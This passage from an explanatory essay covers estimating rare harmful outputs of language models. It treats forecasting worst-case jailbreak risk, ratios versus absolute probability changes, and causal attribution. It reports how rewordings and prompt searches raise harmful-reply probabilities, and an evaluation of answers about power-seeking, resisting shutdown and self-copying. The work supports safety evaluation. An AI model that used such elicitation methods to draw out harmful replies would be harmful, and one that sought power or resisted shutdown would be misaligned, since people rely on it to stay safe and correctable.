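A test of 1,000 queries would probably not produce the behaviour even once, but the pattern in the queries' highest probabilities indicates that a much larger set will contain a query that produces it fairly often. In this example, the worst query in a million is almost a million times more likely to produce the behaviour than the worst in 100, even though nobody designed a prompt to produce it.

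### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that was not trained to refuse wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. For comparison, they also used a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

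The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. They fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. For a persistent user, even an error of a factor of 50 could mean that the true cost is $100 or $250,000 when the estimate is $5,000.

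A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line-fitting method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. For aggregate risk, the line-fitting method's forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, and the simpler method's by 2.5.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed a threshold that no test queries, or almost none, had exceeded. Their forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of six, while the simpler method was typically off by a factor of several thousand.

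Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or a keyword within it, so they did not count other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 replies per query and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The method predicted the change 75% of the time when the worst query's probability was below one half in the test but above one half in the larger set.

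Another experiment tested for misaligned answers without any attempt at misuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those a developer might give a legal or medical assistant. The researchers then gave the same model these instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average absolute error of 0.05. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model acts in more open-ended situations.

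### Why the errors need two scales

Jones and colleagues report the absolute error (the difference between the forecast and the true probability) and the log error (the difference between their base-10 logarithms). Either error can be small when the other is large.

| Forecast | True probability | Absolute error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | about 0.000001 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

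The absolute error in the first row is negligible, but someone relying on the forecast would overestimate the number of attempts needed for a first success by a factor of a thousand. In the second row, the forecast is too low by only a factor of two, but that is a difference of 30 occurrences in every 100 replies.

In the fixed-sentence experiments, forecasts of worst-query risk had an average absolute error below 0.02 but a log error of 1.7. The true probabilities were tiny, so even a forecast of zero would have had a small absolute error. Because the probabilities were higher in the experiment that sampled whole replies, the log error was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, but the absolute error was much larger, at 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix.

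### From 90,000 queries to billions

The largest sets in the worst-query tests had 90,000 queries, and 2.5 billion is about 28,000 times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far but could not test this. The line is fitted to only ten values, so one unusual query can change its slope, and the resulting error grows the further the line is extended.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any harmful reply instead of one fixed sentence. They took 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, put 30% in a test set, and used it to predict how likely the worst query in the remaining set was to exceed various thresholds. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy because the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large and the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both sets.

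Both studies drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, but real users find new uses for a model, and people trying to misuse it change their wording when an attempt fails. A developer could instead search for the worst possible prompt, as many safety researchers do. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may miss prompts that users later find, and may turn up prompts so unusual that no user would send them.

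## Which number should guide a decision, the ratio or the difference?

A decision about a rare harm should depend on the difference between the two probabilities, how bad the harm would be, and the drawbacks of avoiding it. The ratio can't replace the difference, because the same ratio can describe a trivial or a disastrous increase in risk. It can still help someone work out the difference for a new group if they know that group's baseline risk.

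### The expected-utility argument

The argument for the difference uses expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. An outcome's utility is a number for how good or bad the outcome is for the person deciding. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to the theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

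Sprenger and Stegenga (2017), in *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, apply the theory to a patient choosing between two treatments, A and B. They start from four premises:

1. The patient should choose the treatment with the higher expected utility.
2. The patient either recovers, which has utility u, or does not, which has a lower utility, u′.
3. Treatment A has a cost a, and treatment B has a lower cost b. These costs include side effects and any other harm from the treatment.
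4. The recovery rates in the trial are also the patient's own chances of recovery.

If P(A) is the chance of recovery with treatment A, then:

expected utility of A = P(A) × u + [1 − P(A)] × u′ − a

The formula for B has the same form. Subtracting one from the other gives:

advantage of A = [P(A) − P(B)] × (u − u′) − (a − b)

The patient should choose A if its advantage is above zero, which means:

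P(A) − P(B) > (a − b) / (u − u′)

The left side is the absolute change, and the right side is the extra cost of A as a fraction of the value of recovering. A patient who knows the costs, the utilities and the absolute change therefore knows which treatment to choose.

With R as the ratio P(A) / P(B), the same rule becomes:

P(B) × (R − 1) > (a − b) / (u − u′)

This version still contains the baseline, P(B), which can't be worked out from the ratio alone. *How to Measure Effect Sizes for Rational Decision Making* (Jäntgen, 2023) gives an example with a ratio of 1.25 and a right-hand side of 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the baseline is 50%, treatment A adds 12.5 points and is worth its extra cost, but if the baseline is 30%, it adds 7.5 points and is not.

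Jäntgen points out one exception. If the treatments cost the same, any improvement is worth having, so the patient only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 1. But treatments rarely cost the same.

In the Heart Protection Study, which Sprenger and Stegenga describe, 12.9% of people who took a cholesterol-lowering drug died within five years, compared with 14.7% of those who took a placebo. By the rule, the drug is worth taking if its costs and side effects are less than 1.8% as bad as dying. If the same relative reduction, about 12%, applied to a baseline risk of 0.1%, that limit would be about 150 times lower.

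### A harm valued at $1 billion

For a prompt that makes a harmful output more likely, the corresponding calculation is:

added expected loss per reply = (p1 − p0) × value of the harm

The table below applies it to a harm valued at $1 billion.

| Change in probability | Ratio | Added expected loss per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000 | about $1 |
| 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | about $1,000 |
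| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 | about $1 million |

Suppose a human check costs $20 per reply and always prevents the harm. The check is worth paying for in the second and third cases but not in the first, although the ratio is the same in all three.

Severity matters as much as probability. If the harm were valued at $1 million instead, the added losses would be $0.001, $1 and $1,000, and only the $1,000 loss would justify the check. These are losses per reply, so the total loss also depends on how often people use the prompt.

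Any dollar value for a disaster is open to dispute, and Sprenger and Stegenga accept that people may not know or agree on the costs and utilities. The rule can also be used to infer from a choice how bad someone considers a harm. Someone who refuses to pay $20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a harm is treating that harm as less bad than losing $20 million.

The calculation also assumes that the output always causes the harm, but usually it only makes the harm more likely. Another of Sprenger and Stegenga's results helps here. They consider a chain in which exercise affects heart disease only through blood pressure, and show that multiplying the absolute changes at the two links gives the overall change. Ratios do not combine in this way.

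Suppose a set of dangerous instructions raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 10.1%, and a prompt raises the chance that a model outputs them from one in a trillion to one in a million. If the prompt affects the attack only through the instructions, it adds 0.000001 × 0.1, or one in ten million, to the chance of an attack. If an attack would cause $1 billion in losses, the prompt adds $100 to the expected loss. The prompt makes the instructions a million times as likely but the attack only about 1.0001 times as likely, because the attack could already happen without them.

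### When the options come from different trials

Sprenger and Stegenga's rule works when one trial compared A directly with B. Jäntgen considers the case where researchers tested A against one control treatment and B against another. The patient still needs P(A) − P(B), but neither trial measured it.

Suppose 70% of patients recover with treatment A in one trial, compared with 60% of the control group, and 50% recover with treatment B in another trial, compared with 30% of the control group. Choosing the treatment with the larger difference (20 percentage points for B, 10 for A) or the larger ratio (1.67 for B, 1.17 for A) would mean choosing B, even though a higher percentage of patients recovered with A.

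Whether the reported effects are enough depends on what the patient knows about the two baselines:

| Knowledge of the baselines | Are the two differences enough? | Are the two ratios enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Equal, but of unknown size | Yes | Not always |
| Both known | Yes | Yes |

When the baselines are equal, they cancel out of the differences, so subtracting one trial's difference from the other's gives P(A) − P(B). With ratios, the baseline remains:

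P(A) − P(B) = baseline × (ratio for A − ratio for B)

In Jäntgen's example, option A multiplies the baseline probability by 1.25 and option B multiplies it by 1.02. A has an extra cost, which is justified only if it raises the probability by more than 15 percentage points over B. The difference is 16.1 points at a baseline of 70%, so A is better, but only 11.5 points at a baseline of 50%, so B is better.

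Jäntgen concludes that absolute measures are never worse than ratios for making a choice and are sometimes better. But a reader who has the risks with and without treatment doesn't need either measure.

### Applying an effect to a new group

Both arguments assume that the trial's results apply to the patient. Parkkinen (2025), in *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care*, accepts the mathematics but replies that patients often have a different baseline from the people in a trial. If some ratio stays the same across baselines, a doctor can apply it to the patient's own baseline to get the absolute change needed for the decision.

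The hard part is knowing which ratio stays the same. In Parkkinen's example, researchers study one round of Russian roulette without knowing how the game works. The game kills one in six of those who would otherwise have survived the study period. In a population where 1% would have died anyway, 17.5% of players die, a difference of 16.5 percentage points and a risk ratio of 17.5.

In a second population, the baseline risk is 10%. Adding the risk difference from the first population gives a prediction that 26.5% of players will die, but the true figure is 25%. Multiplying by the first population's risk ratio gives 175%, which is impossible. The survival ratio, the chance of surviving with the exposure divided by the chance without it, is five-sixths in both populations. Applying it to the 90% who would otherwise survive gives the correct survival rate, 75%.

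The survival ratio tends to carry over between groups when an exposure can only cause the outcome, and the ordinary risk ratio tends to carry over when the exposure can only prevent it. Parkkinen credits the statistician Mindel Sheps with noticing this pattern in 1958. Even in these cases, other differences between groups can change the effect.

An error in the absolute change doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If the difference measured in the trial is well above the threshold set by the costs and utilities, the true difference may be above it too. The doctor has to judge this without knowing the exact size of the error, because anyone who knew that would also know the true difference.

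Parkkinen also notes that someone who relies on the difference alone must give a rise from 5% to 10% the same weight as a rise from 35% to 40%. A person who places extra value on keeping a risk close to zero needs both probabilities. Parkkinen therefore recommends that studies report the risks themselves.

### Does a prompt's ratio carry over?

There is no general reason to expect a prompt's ratio to carry over to another model or request. Whether it does depends on how the prompt works.

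The prompt may add a fixed amount to the score of a decisive token. The odds ratio is then the same at every baseline, and the ordinary ratio is nearly the same as long as both probabilities are tiny. Or the prompt may open a separate route to the output, with a fixed chance that doesn't depend on the baseline. In that case the survival ratio, which is the probability of not producing the output with the prompt divided by the same probability without it, is the same at every baseline. The absolute change is then almost constant when the baseline is near zero.

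Suppose that a prompt raised an output's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ on one model, and that the baseline on a second model is 10⁻⁹. The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for a $1 billion harm:

| What stays the same | Forecast p1 | Forecast ratio | Added expected loss per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 million | about $1 million |
| Survival ratio | about 1 in a million | about 1,000 | about $1,000 |

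A real prompt may fit neither pattern. In the experiment by Oyama and colleagues, further training of the same model raised the typical ratio about tenfold. Applying the earlier version's ratio to the later one would give an expected loss about a tenth of the true value, even with an exact baseline. The replies in that experiment were long, and the effects on shorter outputs might vary less.

Carrying a ratio over is also less necessary for prompts than for drugs, because a developer can often run the prompt on the new model and measure p1 directly. Using the ratio is most tempting when p1 is so small that measuring it would take too many samples, or when the new model does not exist yet. In those cases, it is hard to check whether the ratio has stayed the same.

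### Is a one-in-a-million chance small enough to ignore?

Under expected utility theory, no probability is too small to count if the harm is large enough. If a harm were valued at $1 quadrillion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it with each reply would be an expected loss of $1,000 per reply. Some people think it is more reasonable to ignore chances this small.

US regulators have often used a risk of one in a million as a cutoff. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) gives several examples, including a federal rule that did not require cleaning up an inactive waste site if it added less than one in a million to a highly exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer. Regulators usually apply these cutoffs to the absolute change in risk. However, the cutoffs are for one person's risk. If 300 million people each had an extra one-in-a-million risk of cancer, about 300 of them would get cancer as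 a result.

Adler doubts that an ideally rational regulator would use such cutoffs. They may save real regulators time and effort, but Adler argues that nobody has a good method for telling which cutoffs save enough effort to justify the mistakes they cause.

Philosophers who defend ignoring small chances often start with the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, although the player has a 75% chance of winning no more than $4. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that always maximising expected utility can lead people to almost certain ruin in such cases. Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes.

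The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* attributes one proposal for ignoring very small probabilities to the French naturalist Buffon, who set the threshold at one in 10,000 in 1777. That was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day. Buffon thought such a man would disregard that chance, but it doesn't follow that he would be right to.

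An outcome's probability also depends on how finely it is described. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet some order always comes up. Similarly, almost every long reply from a language model has a tiny probability as an exact string. Someone who ignored every wording with a probability below one in a million could therefore ignore a harmful behaviour that appears in one reply in 1,000 but is spread across many wordings.

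Many small chances can also add up to a large one. With half a million independent one-in-a-million chances, the probability that at least one event happens is 39%. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith responds that the threshold for ignoring small chances can vary between decisions, so nobody has to ignore all of these chances together. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no version of the threshold works because, depending on how people apply it, they will either ignore risks as serious as a person's certain death or need more information than ordinary people have. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, answer the critics Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful in practice.

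Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* points out that a rule of ignoring chances below some threshold also gives no advice, or bad advice, about choosing between options below it. For example, a person who ignores all chances below one in 100,000 has no reason to prefer a 10⁻¹² chance of a harm to a 10⁻⁶ chance, even when choosing the lower chance has no downside.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a version they call tail discounting, which avoids this objection. For each option, a person sets aside the very worst and very best outcomes, up to some small total probability, and considers them only to break ties. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁵, that person would choose a 10⁻¹² chance of catastrophe over a 10⁻⁶ chance if the choice were free, but would not pay even a cent to eliminate the 10⁻⁶ chance, however large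 the catastrophe.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has an unattractive consequence. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to multiply the years by ten in return for cutting the chance that the ticket works by 0.1%, and keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. A theory must imply that the final ticket is better than the first, that one of the trades is not worth making however large the gain, or that a series of improvements need not lead to something better. They call the first kind of theory "reckless" and the second "timid". They think similar problems arise for harms.

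Their paradox does not show that decisions should follow expected utility, which is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that several of the general objections to moderate views apply to reckless ones too, and that people need not worry much about tiny probabilities of enormous value.

Another approach changes the weights without setting a threshold. The philosopher Lara Buchak has discussed squaring probabilities, so that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize gets a weight of one in a trillion. Squaring has the opposite effect for a harm, because in Buchak's theory the squared probability is the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster then gets a weight of about two in a million, and the $1,000 expected loss from the earlier example would count as about $2,000. A cautious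 person can therefore have reason to give a small risk of disaster more weight than its probability.

Ignoring a tiny probability is easier to justify when the number is little more than a guess. Rethink Priorities argues that evidence is often too coarse to give a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and that rounding it to zero is then sometimes reasonable. A p1 of one in a million, measured from 100 million replies, is based on direct evidence, but a p0 of one in a trillion may well be a guess, because no one has checked the estimation methods at such low probabilities. For a $1 billion harm, rounding p0 to zero changes the added expected loss by only a tenth of a cent per reply, but it makes the ratio undefined.

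## What does a large ratio show, if not that the output is likely?

A large ratio helps explain why an output appeared, even though it is a poor guide to whether the output will appear. If a prompt makes an output a million times likelier and the output then appears, the prompt is almost certainly the reason. When the prompt is unknown, the ratio also measures how strongly the output counts as evidence for a particular prompt. A large ratio is a much less dependable sign that someone is close to finding a prompt that reliably produces the output.

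### Did the prompt make the difference?

Suppose again that a prompt raises an output's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million. A trillion replies with the prompt would contain the output about a million times, and a trillion replies without it would contain the output about once. All but one of the million appearances are therefore extra. Their share of the total is the excess fraction:

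excess fraction = (p1 − p0) / p1 = (ratio − 1) / ratio

For a ratio of a million, the excess fraction is 0.999999, and it hardly depends on an accurate baseline. If p0 were a thousand times higher, the ratio would fall to 1,000, but the excess fraction would still be 0.999.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, relate this fraction to the probability of necessity, which is the chance that, in a single case where an outcome and its supposed cause both happened, the outcome would not have happened without the cause. If nothing else influences both the cause and the outcome, this probability is at least the excess fraction, 1 − 1/ratio, and equals it if the cause never prevents the outcome. For the prompt, the probability of necessity must therefore lie between 0.999999 and 1.

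Courts have often used a ratio above 2 as a test of legal responsibility, because a ratio that high puts the probability of necessity above 50%. A ratio of a million far exceeds that threshold.

Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which in this example is the chance that adding the prompt would have produced the output in a case where both were absent. That chance is only about one in a million. Similarly, nearly every lottery ticket loses, even though no one can win without one.

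### Greenland's warning about the excess fraction

In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland warned against treating the excess fraction as the probability that an exposure caused a particular case. He wrote that expert witnesses make this mistake so often that it has entered legislation and judicial precedents.

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) shows how the two can differ. In its example, 24 former military personnel develop leukaemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear test. Without the exposure, 18 would have done so, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%.

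The radiation might have caused six of the cases and had no effect on the others, in which case the probability of causation is also 25%. Or it might have made every case start five years earlier. It would then have contributed to all 24 cases, although 18 of those people would have developed leukaemia within the 20 years anyway. The case counts are the same either way, so telling the two apart requires biological knowledge.

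The excess fraction leaves out cases that the exposure merely brought forward. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) explains that courts count an exposure as a cause even if the harm would have happened later without it. The usual mistake of treating the excess fraction as the probability of causation therefore makes that probability look too low. For a single reply, this does not weaken the conclusion about the prompt, because an excess fraction of 0.999999 can understate the probability by at most 0.000001.

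The warning does matter over many replies. In a trillion replies, the prompt raises the chance that the output appears at least once from 63% to almost 100%, so the excess fraction is only 37%. But the prompt would nearly always make the output first appear earlier, on average at about the millionth reply instead of about the trillionth. Greenland and Robins give an extreme example. Everyone born in 1860 who caught rabies and developed symptoms died of it, but all would have died within 120 years anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero.

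Controlling the prompt removes a different problem, that something else may explain the association. Suppose people who use a certain phrase also ask riskier questions, which would produce the output with a probability of one in two million even without the phrase. The output appears in one in a million of the replies they get, and in one in a trillion of the replies everyone else gets. Comparing the two groups gives a ratio of about a million, but the phrase itself only doubles the probability, so the lower limit on the probability of necessity is 50% instead of 99.9999%.

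Because sampling is random, what would have happened without the prompt depends on what one assumes about the random draw. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies outcomes that remain random even when all their causes are fixed, and shows that Tian and Pearl's general limits still apply. If there are no hidden causes, the probability of necessity is exactly 1 − p0, or 0.999999999999 in this example.

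If an output has probability p0 without the prompt, a fresh draw without the prompt would give something else with probability 1 − p0. This figure does not depend on p1, the output's probability with the prompt, so it is the same even for a prompt that has no effect. If a one-in-a-trillion output happened to follow such a prompt, a fresh draw without it would almost certainly have given something else. The excess fraction, (p1 − p0)/p1, is zero for a prompt with no effect, so it better measures what a prompt contributes.

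### Which part of the prompt was responsible?

A high excess fraction applies to the whole prompt, which may contain hundreds of tokens. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use a log-ratio to score each token's importance to a given reply:

token's score = ln(reply's probability with the full prompt / reply's probability with that token unknown)

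To calculate the denominator, the method puts every token in the vocabulary into that position in turn and averages the resulting probabilities of the reply, giving more weight to tokens that fit the rest of the prompt. A high score means that the reply would have been much less likely with a typical substitute. The study applied the method to eight models and seven prompts.

The average includes the original token, which limits the score. If the original token has half the weight, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if the reply would be impossible with any other token. Predictable words can therefore get low scores even when the reply depends on them.

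The scores can also add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of responsibility. If a prompt works only when it contains two particular phrases, removing either one removes nearly the whole effect, so each phrase has an excess fraction close to 1 and the two add up to almost 2.

### Is the ratio a measure of evidence?

Philosophers of science have debated a similar choice between ratios and differences. They ask how much a piece of evidence, E, supports or "confirms" a hypothesis, H. Three common measures are:

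- difference = P(H given E) − P(H)
- ratio = P(H given E) / P(H)
- likelihood ratio = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The log-ratio ranks cases in the same order as the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows that the likelihood ratio equals the odds ratio. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence".

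Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination* recounts George Schlesinger's argument for the ratio, which compares two pieces of bad news. In one, an inspection finds a flaw in a type of aircraft, which raises the probability of a crash on any flight from one in a billion to one in 100. In the other, bad weather raises a soldier's risk of dying on a glider mission from 26% to 27%. Both risks rise by about one percentage point, but the news about the aircraft seems far more significant.

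Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, gives a case that favours measuring evidence by the difference in probability rather than the ratio. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 seems much weaker than evidence that raises one from 0.1 to 0.9, yet its ratio is slightly higher (10 compared with 9).

Roche adds a case in which two outcomes have the same ratio. A deck of 10,000 cards has 99 diamond face cards, one heart face card and 9,900 black cards that are not face cards. Learning that a randomly drawn card is a face card makes both "diamond" and "heart" 100 times as likely as before, but "diamond" is now 99% likely and "heart" only 1%.

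| Case | Change in probability | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.000000001 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 million | 10.1 million |
| Glider | 0.26 to 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Christensen's weaker evidence | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0009 | 10 | 10.01 |
| Christensen's stronger evidence | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 81 |
| Diamond | 0.0099 to 0.99 | 0.98 | 100 | 9,901 |
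| Heart | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.0099 | 100 | 101 |

The likelihood ratio gives the intuitive ranking in all three pairs, but Roche also gives an example that counts against it. If worse weather raised a soldier's chance of death from 1% to 99%, that would seem stronger confirmation than the news about the aircraft, but the likelihood ratio is lower for the soldier (9,801) than for the aircraft (10.1 million).

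Roche suggests that the likelihood ratio measures how well the evidence separates a true hypothesis from a false one. Christensen doubts that "support" has a single exact meaning. For example, an interest group's support for a politician could mean the amount it gives, its share of the campaign's funds, or how badly the campaign would do without it.

Schlesinger's example also depends on the final probability. If the inspection had raised the risk of a crash from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, the ratio would still be 10 million, but passengers would have little reason to change their plans. The example shows that a large ratio can matter when the final probability is one in 100, which is very high for a plane crash. It gives no reason to think that a large ratio matters as much when the final probability is one in a million.

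A prompt also differs from the aircraft inspection in a more basic way. The inspection changed only what people knew about a flaw the aircraft already had, while a prompt changes how often the model produces the output. The prompt is therefore a cause of the output as well as evidence about it.

The ratio does measure evidence when someone reasons from the output back to the prompt. If investigators find the output in a service's records but do not know what the user typed, then:

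odds that the query contained the prompt = odds before seeing the output × (p1 / p0)

Under the "law of likelihood", as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, p1 / p0 measures how strongly the output supports the hypothesis that the query contained the prompt. But strong evidence can still leave that hypothesis improbable. If only one query in ten million contains the prompt, a ratio of a million raises the odds from about 1:10,000,000 to 1:10, a probability of 9%, as in the earlier exposure-share table.

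An estimated ratio may also be weak evidence that the prompt has any effect. Suppose a researcher finds the output once in a million replies with the prompt and never in a million without it. If the prompt had no effect, a single occurrence would be equally likely in either group. Five occurrences with the prompt and none without it would be better evidence, because a prompt with no effect would produce that split only one time in 32.

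### How far has a search for a better prompt come?

On a logarithmic scale, one in a million is halfway between one in a trillion and certainty. This scale is useful to someone searching for a prompt that produces a particular text. If a change to the prompt raises the text's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, its logprob rises from −27.6 to −13.8. Ten thousand sampled replies would almost certainly not include the text before or after the change, so counting its occurrences would not reveal the progress.

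A large ratio does not show that another improvement of the same size would make the output certain. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, found early evidence that distance on this scale is a poor guide to how hard the search for a prompt will be. They looked for short prompts that, when placed before a passage from Wikipedia, would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are old by current standards.

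Prompts of up to ten tokens could make the passage's real next token the most likely one at least 97% of the time. They could do the same for the 75 tokens that each model already ranked highest at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from the most to the least likely, the prompts succeeded for 46% of targets on Falcon-7b.

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with prompts of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets the researchers reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to the length of the prompt needed. A very low starting probability therefore does not always mean a long search.

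The failures are harder to interpret, because the search may have missed prompts that would have worked. But Bhargava and colleagues proved that a single self-attention layer, the part of a model that passes information between tokens, cannot produce some targets with any prompt of a given length. This happens when the existing text pushes the layer's output too far from the target. The largest error a prompt could correct grows at most in proportion to its length. The proof does not cover whole models, and the experiments covered only single tokens under greedy decoding.

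Later work has not turned these findings into a general theory. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) survey language-model research that uses control theory, the engineering study of how to steer a system. They describe the field as fragmented, with "no unified framework".

If each change to the prompt added the same amount to a decisive token's score, as in the earlier softmax example, a second change would raise the token's probability from one in a million to one half. But the second change may add much less than the first, for example if it only repeats a helpful instruction.

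One token can also limit further increases in a long text's probability. Suppose that 39 tokens of a 40-token text have a combined probability of one in a million, and the remaining token has a probability of one in a million. A prompt that makes the 39 tokens nearly certain makes the text a million times likelier. The next millionfold increase has to come from the remaining token, which may not be affected by whatever made the other 39 predictable.

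Progress can also be faster than one would expect from the scale. As described earlier, a single rewording raised the probability of one harmful reply from an estimated one in a million to 19%.

The share of the distance to certainty that a rise covers, measured on a logarithmic scale, also depends on the starting point. A longer wording that rose from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻⁶ would have covered 80% of the distance, but it would be no more likely to appear than one that had covered half by rising from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. The target is also a choice. Someone who can make a thousand attempts may need a probability of only one in 1,000, and a rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ covers two-thirds of the distance to that. How much further the probability must rise depends on its current value and the target, so the ratio achieved so far adds little.

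### What would an irrelevant change have done?

A ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how much the output's probability moves when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. Höfler notes that researchers have to choose what to compare a treatment with. Drug trials often use a placebo because patients may respond to being treated, whatever the drug does. A model may likewise respond to the mere presence of extra text.

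A French sentence, for example, is a very unlikely reply to an English question. A French prompt might make that sentence a million times more likely, but so might almost any other French text. A claim that the prompt's content matters should therefore be tested by comparing the prompt with other French prompts rather than an empty one.

A researcher can test this by making many irrelevant changes of about the same length in the same place, and calculating the ratio for the same output each time, with the same model and decoding settings. If the prompt were no different from 199 irrelevant changes, its ratio would have only a one in 200 chance of being the highest. Shilpika and colleagues make a similar comparison by replacing each token with its possible substitutes, but their score uses only the average over those substitutes. A researcher also needs to know how widely the results vary.

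The comparison should also allow for how the researcher found the prompt. A prompt chosen as the best of 10,000 candidates should be compared with the best of 10,000 irrelevant changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the log-ratios of irrelevant changes follow a bell curve around zero, and that about two-thirds of these changes alter the output's probability by less than a factor of 32 in either direction. Only about one irrelevant change in 30,000 would then make the output a million times likelier. But if a researcher tried 10,000 such changes and kept the best, its ratio would typically be about half a million, with a 27% chance of exceeding a million.

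These comparisons take little compute for one exact wording but much more for a behaviour, which needs a new estimate after each change. However, the researcher can bound a tiny probability instead of measuring it. If the behaviour never appears in 30 million replies after an irrelevant change, its probability under that change is below one in ten million with 95% confidence. A prompt that gives the behaviour a probability of one in a million therefore makes it at least ten times as likely as the irrelevant change does.

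## How do reports of jailbreaks and elicitation mislead when they give only the increase?

A report that gives only the increase can put results in the wrong order, because the largest ratios often come from the lowest baselines. For example, Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful reply to 25 rewordings of each request. For a few randomly chosen requests, they list the original wording's probability beside the highest estimate among the rewordings. Three of their six rows are below.

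| Model and request | Original wording | Most harmful rewording | Ratio | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, first request | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | 300 million | 0.15 points |
| Phi-4, second request | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 200,000 | 19 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, second request | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 2,250 | 45 points |

Ranking these rows by absolute change instead of ratio reverses their order. Someone using the most harmful rewording would need, on average, about 670 attempts to get a harmful reply in the first row, five in the second and two in the third.

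The largest ratio is also the least reliable, because it depends on the doubtful baseline estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹². If the true baseline were one in ten million, the ratio would be only 15,000.

Another row has an estimated baseline of 0.0 and a prompted probability of 0.14. The absolute change is 14 percentage points, but a ranking by ratio has to leave the row out or treat its ratio as infinite.

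The table also compares one original wording with the highest of 25 estimates, which would produce a large ratio even if rewording did not generally raise the probability. Suppose the output's probability varied at random across wordings, with about two-thirds of the values within a factor of ten of the median. The highest of 25 would then typically be about 90 times the median. The experiment therefore indicates how much the most harmful of 25 rewordings can matter, but not the effect of a typical one.

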